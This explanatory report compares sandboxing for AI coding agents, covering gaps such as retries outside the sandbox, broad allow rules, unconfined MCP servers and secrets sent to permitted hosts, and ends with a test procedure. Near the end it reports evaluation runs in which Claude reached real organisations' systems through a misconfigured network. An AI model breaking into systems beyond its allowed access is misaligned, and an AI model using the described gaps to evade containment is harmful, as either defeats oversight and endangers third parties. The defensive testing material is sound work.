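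The user then chooses how Claude Code approves sandboxed commands. In "auto-allow" mode, most of them run without a prompt. In "regular permissions" mode, they go through the same approval rules as other commands. The file and network limits are the same in both.

Auto-allow can bypass a prompt that the user expects. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the built-in editing tool prompts the user before it changes a file, but a sandboxed shell command can change the same file without a prompt. Someone who wants to approve every edit should therefore choose regular permissions.

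Some checks remain in auto-allow mode. Claude Code still blocks commands that match a deny rule and prompts for specific commands the user has asked to approve, such as `git push`. Commands that delete a critical directory also go through the normal approval rules. Commands that start by setting a variable, such as `FOO=bar npm test`, do too, because the variable can change which program runs.

The list of permitted hosts starts empty. In Manual mode, when a command tries to contact a new host, the user can allow it for the current session or save the permission for future sessions.

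The sandbox is much weaker if the user has turned off all approval prompts. The proxy then lets commands connect to hosts that aren't on the permitted list, and a command that fails inside the sandbox can run again outside it. To keep both limits, the user has to turn on the strict host list and disable retries outside the sandbox.

Older approval rules can also unexpectedly let commands run outside the sandbox. Suppose a user allowed every `curl` command to avoid repeated prompts, and later turned on the sandbox. If a `curl` command fails inside the sandbox, the same rule approves a retry outside it. Anthropic lets users add another rule that forces a prompt for every such retry.

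The sandbox settings also apply to subagents, which are agents that Claude Code starts to handle part of a task. A background session runs in its own process and follows its own settings. If the user lets Claude control the screen, it works on the real desktop, with permission prompts for each application instead of a sandbox.

Anthropic offers the sandbox runtime for users who want to enclose the whole process. In November 2026 it was a beta research preview, so its settings may change. The user writes a settings file and starts Claude Code through the `srt` command. On Linux, the runtime grants write access only to paths that already exist, so on a new computer the user has to create Claude Code's configuration files before the first launch.

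The `srt` command can also start a single MCP server inside a sandbox. This could suit a user who trusts the harness but not a particular server, and wants different limits for the two.

### Cursor's choices

*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains why Cursor's engineers chose Seatbelt over other mechanisms on macOS. Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. A program the agent had written or altered could then have inherited the trust that users place in Cursor.

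On macOS, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Zed all depend on Seatbelt, which Apple introduced in 2007 and deprecated in 2016. Chrome and other major applications also still use it. If Apple removed it, all four coding tools would need a replacement.

Cursor also lets users list files that the agent shouldn't see. On macOS, Seatbelt can check each path when a program tries to use it. On Linux, Cursor has to find the listed files first and cover them with copies that the command can't read. Haugland says this is the slowest part of setting up the Linux sandbox.

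In February 2026, Cursor reported that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that about a third of requests on supported platforms ran with the sandbox. Cursor had introduced it over the previous three months, so its use may have grown since.

In Cursor, commands have no network access by default. If the user allows it, the default settings as of May 2026 limit commands to hosts on the user's own list and a long built-in list. The built-in list includes package registries but also broad sites such as `github.com` and `google.com`. Users can instead restrict commands to hosts on their own list.

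A command may still need approval even if its host is on the list. In the 2026 forum thread *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, a user expected a command to run automatically because the built-in list included its host. A reply explained that the list filters traffic while a command runs but doesn't affect approval. The model had requested general network access and had no information about which hosts were on the list.

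### Products that enclose another vendor's agent

Docker Sandboxes supports eight agents, including Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Inside its virtual machine, the agent has administrator rights and its own Docker service, so it can install packages and build containers without access to the host's Docker service.

The user picks one of three network policies at first sign-in. "Open" allows everything except private networks and similar addresses. "Balanced" allows common development sites, and "Locked Down" allows nothing until the user adds a host. A proxy on the host machine adds credentials from the user's keychain to the agent's requests.

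The workspace is less well protected. The virtual machine shares it with the host, so the agent's changes appear immediately in the developer's own copy. Docker warns that the shared files include Git hooks and editor tasks, so code the agent puts in them could still run on the host later.

A virtual machine therefore separates the agent from the host's kernel, but doesn't by itself protect paths inside the workspace as lighter sandboxes do. Docker recommends reviewing these files after each session, and offers an option to put the agent's work on a separate Git branch for review.

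OpenShell relies on the host's kernel but controls network access more precisely. Its proxy can filter connections by the program making them as well as by destination. An administrator could therefore let the harness contact the model provider without letting a test suite in the same sandbox do so.

This precision requires a policy that fits each agent. According to NVIDIA, the default policy in March 2026 fully covered Claude Code but did not cover Codex. Without a custom policy, the proxy would block Codex from contacting its own model. The policy also applies Landlock on a best-effort basis, so protection depends on the host's kernel.

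Red Hat compared OpenShell with its own product, which runs containers in small virtual machines. It set up the same agent with OpenShell alone, with a virtual machine alone and with both. A command that tried to send secrets to an outside server succeeded in the virtual machine alone but failed under OpenShell. An attack on a flaw in the Linux kernel affected other containers when OpenShell was the only protection, but failed in the virtual machine. Neither attack succeeded with both protections.

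Red Hat tried only one attack of each kind, and its virtual machine had no network filter. The results confirm that the two products cover different threats but don't show how well either would resist a determined attacker. A user doesn't necessarily need two separate products, since Docker Sandboxes combines a virtual machine with a filtering proxy.

### How organisations enforce settings

A company may want every developer to use a sandbox that they can't switch off. Its administrators can deliver settings through the vendor's online service or the software that manages company computers.

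OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, from June 2026, distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session. Codex restores the managed defaults the next time it starts. Setting a sandbox mode as a managed default therefore doesn't enforce it.

OpenAI uses both kinds of setting for its own developers, according to its May 2026 account. The requirements allow only the read-only and workspace-write modes, so developers can't give Codex unrestricted access. They also turn on the network proxy, permit OpenAI's own domains and a Microsoft sign-in host, and block the text-sharing site `pastebin.com`. Access to an unfamiliar host needs approval. Web search can use only OpenAI's index.

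Other settings keep login credentials in the operating system's secure store and require developers to sign in through the company's ChatGPT workspace. Activity by those accounts then appears in the company's logs.

OpenAI's published settings also include some convenient but broad permissions. They make the entire `~/development` directory writable, which saves approval prompts when a task involves several projects, but an agent that reads hostile text in one project could change the code of another. The settings let commands contact services on the developer's own computer as well.

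Codex combines requirements from three places, in this order of priority:

1. OpenAI's cloud service, for business customers.
2. Device-management settings on macOS.
3. A requirements file on the computer.

If two of these sources set the same field, Codex uses the value from the higher-priority source. If that source leaves a field empty, a lower-priority source can fill it. When a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user.

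If Codex has no valid saved copy of the cloud requirements and can't download one, it continues without them. This could happen on a new laptop with an unreliable connection. An administrator can reduce the risk by also putting the essential requirements in the local file, which doesn't need to be downloaded.

If a developer belongs to several groups, Codex applies only the first matching group rule. It ignores the others, even for settings the first rule leaves out. If the first rule sets a sandbox mode and the second requires approval prompts, for example, the approval requirement doesn't apply to that developer.

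Codex's requirements can also cover parts of the agent outside the command sandbox. Administrators can restrict MCP servers to an approved list, and Codex checks both a server's name and the command or web address that identifies it. They can forbid particular shell commands or require approval for them. These rules can't pre-approve a command, so they can only make a developer's existing rules stricter.

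Administrators can list the permission profiles that users may select. Codex then denies every other profile, including any that OpenAI adds in a later version, so an update can't introduce a looser option without the administrator's consent.

Claude Code lets an administrator require the command sandbox, but developers can still add some exceptions by default. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, the administrator's choice overrides the developer's for on/off settings. For lists, such as permitted hosts, Claude Code combines the administrator's entries with the developer's, so a developer can widen access unless the administrator locks the list.

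Administrators can lock the lists of permitted hosts and of paths exempt from a read restriction, but not the lists of extra writable directories or of commands that run outside the sandbox. Developers can still add to those two lists in their own settings, even when the company requires the sandbox and the repository can't add to them. This suits a company that trusts its developers more than the projects they open, but a developer can still add a broad exception to finish a task.

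Anthropic says the command sandbox is the only boundary Claude Code can require by itself. A company that wants the whole agent in a container has to use its device-management software to stop developers from running Claude Code outside it.

In Cursor, by contrast, an administrator's list of permitted hosts replaces the lists from the user and the repository. According to Cursor's November 2026 reference, administrators can also limit reads to the workspace for everyone, and users can't weaken the built-in protection for certain files.

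Managed settings control only the tool that reads them. A developer can still open an ordinary terminal and run the same command with full access, or install a different agent if the company allows it.

### Common practices and differences

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Zed all let a sandboxed agent write to the project but block most writes elsewhere. They also keep commands off the network until a user, a rule or a classifier permits a connection. The agent can request an exception when it needs more access. The tools differ mainly in how much the user has to configure and which exceptions they allow.

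The tools differ in how they treat `.git`. Codex makes the whole directory read-only, so an agent needs an exception to commit. Zed also makes it read-only, but its agent can't request write access, because a hook written there would run outside the sandbox. Claude Code and Cursor protect only the hooks and configuration in `.git`, so their agents can commit without an exception.

Vendors also differ on whether the agent can change files that contain instructions for the model. Claude Code's sandbox protects a project's skills and custom commands. Cursor leaves the equivalent directories writable, which lets the agent update its own instructions, but hostile text that it saves there could steer it again in a later session.

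By default, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor let commands read most of the disk, though users can set tighter limits. Cursor's default setting, for example, leaves the directory of SSH keys readable. Its stricter setting, available since version 3.23, lets commands read only the list of known servers in that directory. Docker Sandboxes and OpenShell give an agent a smaller set of files from the start.

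A read rule may also cover only part of the agent. Claude Code's sandbox rules don't apply to its built-in reading tool. Conversely, according to OpenAI, an administrator's read rule in Codex on native Windows stops the built-in file tools but not programs run through the shell.

MCP servers are often outside these limits. The command sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex don't confine them, and under GitHub's July 2026 rules, the firewall for Copilot's cloud agent didn't cover them.

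The tools also respond differently when they can't provide the expected sandbox. By default, Claude Code runs commands without it, while Cursor on Linux asks for approval first. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the sandbox policy.

Tools differ in how much a repository can influence the sandbox. Cursor combines the writable paths in a repository's settings with the user's own, and also combines their permitted hosts unless an administrator has set a list. Codex ignores a project's settings until the user trusts the project, and Claude Code rejects some project settings even after the user trusts the project.

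## What does confinement cost, and how can it be tested?

A sandbox takes time to start, and it can slow a program whenever it has to check one of the program's requests. Start-up time also influences when confinement begins. Developers can create a fast-starting sandbox for every command, but they usually have to prepare a slow-starting one in advance or reuse it.

### Sandlock: fixed rules and a supervisor

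Sandlock, the Linux sandbox by Wang and Zheng, confines individual commands without administrator rights, container images or control groups. The kernel enforces rules known in advance, and a supervising program makes decisions that depend on what a command does while it runs. Like other launchers that use Landlock, Sandlock restricts a forked child before the child executes the command. It also installs a seccomp filter that pauses a few system calls until the supervisor responds. The child executes the command only after the parent confirms that the supervisor is ready, so the limits apply from the command's first instruction.

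Rules such as "connect only to this host" require the supervisor. When the command tries to connect, the kernel pauses the call. The supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself, so another thread in the command can't swap the address between the check and the connection. Sandlock also looks up each permitted hostname once, at the start, and keeps the result, which prevents DNS rebinding.

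The harness can tighten the rules while a command is running. For example, it can allow network access while a package installs, then revoke that access when the supervisor detects that the test runner has started. Sandlock blocks an operation if it can't safely decide whether to allow it. It also won't run on kernels older than Linux 6.12, which lack some of the Landlock rules it needs.

The resource limits are weaker without control groups. The supervisor counts the memory that a program requests, but it misses some kinds of memory growth. Wang and Zheng consider these limits sufficient against accidental overuse but recommend control groups against hostile programs.

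### What Sandlock's tests measured

Wang and Zheng timed `/bin/echo`, a program that prints a line of text and exits, on a computer with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. Over 20 runs, Sandlock added a median of about 5 milliseconds, bringing the total to about 6. Docker took roughly 44 times as long, or about a quarter of a second. Their comparison table also lists about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, which Claude Code and Codex use on Linux, but they don't say how they got that figure.

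A benchmark measured how much Sandlock slows a program by sending 100,000 requests to Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. Redis handled about as many requests per second in Sandlock as it did unconfined, and about 76% as many in Docker. The test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, which require little work from the supervisor.

Supervised operations are slower. When Sandlock confined both ends of a connection and the supervisor handled each message, a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20. Wang and Zheng estimate that a request to a language model takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so the extra 35 microseconds is negligible by comparison. It could matter more for a program that exchanges thousands of small messages with a local database.

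Wang and Zheng tested their own system on one computer and describe the evaluation as preliminary. Python, `make`, Node.js and the test runner pytest worked without modification, but the paper gives no timings for a software build. A build that opens thousands of files could be slower if the supervisor has to handle each file operation, as it does in Sandlock's default method for making file changes reversible.

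### Slower sandboxes

Sandboxes that need a complete software environment can take much longer to start. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a container whose image was not yet on the machine took 17.4 seconds to become ready. Downloading and unpacking one layer, which held three Python packages, took 15.0 of those seconds. A sandbox restored from a snapshot, a saved copy of a running sandbox with one of those packages already loaded, was ready in 0.29–0.42 seconds.

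Restore time grows with the size of the snapshot. In their measurements on a 96-core server, it was approximately:

restore time = 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × size in megabytes

A 100 MB snapshot would therefore take about 0.63 seconds. Adding packages to a snapshot speeds up scripts that use them but slows down the others, so Readie stores a few dozen snapshots and chooses the one with the lowest expected total time for each script. For 1,535 data-science scripts, start-up took 0.33 hours with Readie, compared with 7.31 hours when every sandbox installed its packages from scratch.

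*SpecBox* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) measured startup times for 32 sandboxed tool environments of the kind agents use through the Model Context Protocol. Most took 2–4 seconds, and the slowest took about 20.

The last column of the table multiplies each time by 200 to give the total for a session with 200 commands if each command got a new sandbox. The sources used different machines and defined "ready" differently, so only the large differences are meaningful.

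| Who measured it | What started | Time per start | Time for 200 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zheng | `/bin/echo` in Sandlock | 5 ms added | 1 second |
| Wang and Zheng | `/bin/echo` in Docker | About 0.26 s in total | 53 seconds |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | A snapshot with one Python package loaded | 0.29–0.42 s | 58–84 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues | A typical sandboxed tool | 2–4 s | 7–13 minutes |
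| Sivaraman and colleagues | A container with an image to download | 17.4 s | 58 minutes |

### What start-up time means for enrolment

Confinement adds 5 milliseconds per command, a delay too small to justify running short commands unconfined. The harness can give every command a new sandbox with its own policy, as in the earlier npm example.

When a sandbox takes several seconds to start, developers are more likely to use one for a whole session. The agent then waits only once, but files and background processes left by one command can affect the next.

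Preparing the sandbox in advance avoids most of the wait without delaying confinement. In an interactive session, the harness can start the sandbox while the user types. SpecBox starts it while the model is still writing, by guessing from the partial text which tool the model will call. A wrong guess wastes some memory, but no command runs unconfined. The complete system, which also reuses earlier results and speeds up data transfer, reduced the delay in the slowest 1% of cases by up to a factor of 2.9 compared with starting sandboxes on demand.

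SpecBox's guesswork lowered its peak memory use by 45.9% compared with a system that kept every sandbox running. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* describes a similar trade-off in data from more than 100 agent sandboxes on a commercial platform.

This 2026 paper found that the sandboxes were idle most of the time, with short bursts of activity when a tool ran. Keeping an idle sandbox running costs money, but so does repeatedly saving and restoring it.

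The ordering rule still applies to a prepared sandbox, so its file and network limits must be in force before any untrusted code runs. The snapshot's contents also matter because every copy receives them. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that some packages modify others as they load, which can affect a script that does not import them. A credential or open connection in the snapshot would also reach every copy, so developers should take the snapshot before adding any secrets.

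Start-up is only part of a task, so speeding it up shortens the whole task by a smaller factor. When Sivaraman and colleagues replayed code that an agent had written for three benchmarks, Readie cut start-up time by a factor of 9.1 but total time by a factor of only 1.3. The total didn't include the time the model spent writing the code, so the overall speed-up for users would be even smaller.

Stronger isolation can also slow data transfer. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines that the processor isolates from each other and from the host. On a development board, the channel between them carried 51–70% less data per second than a local socket inside one machine. The researchers judged the effect on typical agent tasks to be limited.

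### Effort for users and developers

Besides adding delay, sandboxes can be inconvenient to use. *SideKernel* includes an informal survey of 68 people who use coding agents, of whom 26 were using a sandbox and 35 had never used one. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found file sharing difficult or slow. The respondents came largely from the author's professional and university networks, so they may not represent developers in general. Their answers still suggest that users care less about a few milliseconds of delay than about whether a sandbox works with their existing tools.

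Building a sandbox also takes a lot of work. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that native sandboxes such as those in Codex and Gemini CLI take several thousand lines of code. The developers of another agent, Pi, decided against a partial sandbox inside the agent's own process because users could easily mistake it for a security boundary.

### What Red Hat's benchmark adds

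Red Hat's July 2026 comparison of OpenShell and virtual machines measured whether attacks succeeded. Red Hat called the results "benchmark data", but they include no start-up times or running costs, so they can't show how much overhead a second layer of isolation adds. The comparison's method is still useful for testing sandboxes.

Red Hat ran the attack commands directly instead of asking the model to issue them, because a refusal by the model would have hidden whether the sandbox worked. Red Hat also checked for effects outside the sandbox. In the data theft tests, a server recorded every request it received. In the kernel flaw tests, the attack targeted a harmless marker file, and Red Hat started a new container from the same image to check whether the file had changed there too. Red Hat cleared the host's cached files between tests so that one test couldn't affect the next.

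### A network connection that nobody expected

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access in six of those runs to the real systems of three organisations. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the environments knew about it until the review.

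The six runs are those in which Claude broke into real systems, so we can't tell from the figures how many runs had an open connection. Anthropic later found more transcripts from environments with internet access that the first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

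Anthropic said that checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledged that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration for protection. It now asks its partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation.

Reading the settings may not be enough, because a reviewer can share the mistaken assumptions of whoever wrote them. Trying a connection from inside the environment tests it as it actually runs. The misconfiguration affected machines that Claude accessed during the exercises, so testers should try a connection from every machine the agent can use, including those it reaches later.

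### A harmless test procedure

A developer can test a coding agent's sandbox with invented data and a server they control. The preparation has four steps:

1. Create a disposable project, and choose a path outside it where the sandbox should block writes.
2. Put a file with an invented password outside the project, and add a sandbox rule that denies access to it. Without such a rule, many coding tools allow the read by default.
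3. Set up a test web server that logs requests, and leave its hostname off the list of permitted hosts.
4. Write a short script that tries to create a file at the chosen path, read the invented password and contact the server. The request should contain only a test label and the time.

The developer should first run the script in an ordinary terminal, where all three attempts should succeed. Otherwise, a failure caused by a mistyped path or a switched-off server could look like the sandbox working. After deleting the file the script creates, they can ask the agent to run the same script.

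The developer should approve the command if the harness asks, but refuse any request to permit the host or retry outside the sandbox. They should then check for the new file and read the server's log themselves, since the agent's account may be wrong. In Claude Code, typing the command at the `!` prompt doesn't test the sandbox, because commands entered there usually run outside it, according to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation.

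The script should also try some permitted actions, such as writing inside the project, because a sandbox that blocked everything would pass a test of only forbidden actions. Wang and Zheng paired permitted and forbidden actions for files and network connections, and all ten of their checks gave the expected result.

The developer then repeats the attempts from other parts of the agent. In the table, the per-command column is based on Anthropic's October 2026 documentation for Claude Code. The whole-process column lists the results a correctly configured sandbox around the entire agent should produce.

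| Where the attempts come from | Per-command sandbox | Whole-process sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| A shell command | All three fail | All three fail |
| A child process of that command | All three fail | All three fail |
| The built-in file tool (write and read only) | Depends on the harness's permission rules | Both fail |
| A local MCP server | All three succeed | All three fail |
| A hook that runs at start-up | All three succeed | All three fail |
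| A shell command, with a required sandbox program missing | All three can succeed if the tool fails open; the agent exits if it fails closed | The agent doesn't start |

Some of the successes in the per-command column are documented behaviour, not bugs. They show which parts of the agent need another form of protection. Results also differ between products. For example, Codex's sandbox covers its built-in file operations, so both file-tool attempts should fail there.

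For the child-process test, the script can start a second program that waits a few seconds before making its attempts. This checks whether the limits still apply after the original command has ended. For the MCP test, the developer can write a small local server with one tool that runs the script.

The start-up test needs a hook that runs the script when a session begins. If the agent displays a project trust prompt, the developer should wait and check the server's log before answering it. The log should show no request. Once the developer trusts the project, the results should match the table.

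If a daemon enrols the agent after launch, the script can repeat its attempts every tenth of a second and record the times. If the last successful connection is at 4.8 seconds and the first failure is at 4.9, the network limits took effect between those times. File limits may begin at a different moment, so the script should record them separately. Attempts at this rate could miss a gap shorter than a tenth of a second. Repeating the test on a busy machine shows whether enrolment takes longer there.

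For a hosted agent, the test should run during both set-up and the agent's work. In Codex cloud, for example, a connection to the test server should succeed from the set-up script and fail once the agent starts work, unless the user has enabled internet access for that phase.

The test of how Claude Code behaves without bubblewrap should run in a disposable virtual machine, where removing the program can't affect other work. After removing it, the developer has to restart Claude Code, which should then show a warning or exit, depending on the `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` setting.

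Afterwards, the developer should remove the hook, the test server and any files the script created. They should repeat the test after updating the agent or changing its settings, because several of the behaviours in the table have changed between versions.

A sandbox can pass these tests and still allow misuse of a permitted host, which is how both successful attacks got past Commey's Zero-Trust Agent Cells. To test for that, the developer can put the server on the permitted list and check whether the invented password reaches it. If the sandbox filters only by hostname, any program that can read the password can send it to that server.
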